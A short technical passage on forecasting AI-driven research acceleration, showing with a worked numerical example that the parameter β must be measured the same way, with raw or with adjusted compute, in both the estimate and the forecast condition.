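The first two parts work through research, so the condition divides them by β. β is larger when an analyst estimates it with adjusted compute, because β_raw = β_adj − λκε. Using the larger value without adding the gain from experiments that need less compute makes both parts too small. The third part does not change, because it works without any new algorithms.

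Suppose β_raw is 1 and β_adj is 1.5, and that with raw compute the three parts are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their sum is 1.1, so progress accelerates. Dividing the first two parts by 1.5 instead of 1 lowers the total to 0.8, and the forecast wrongly becomes a slowdown. Subtracting 0.5, the gain from experiments needing less compute, from β_adj restores the original result. The estimate and the forecast therefore still need to use the same measure when hardware is growing.
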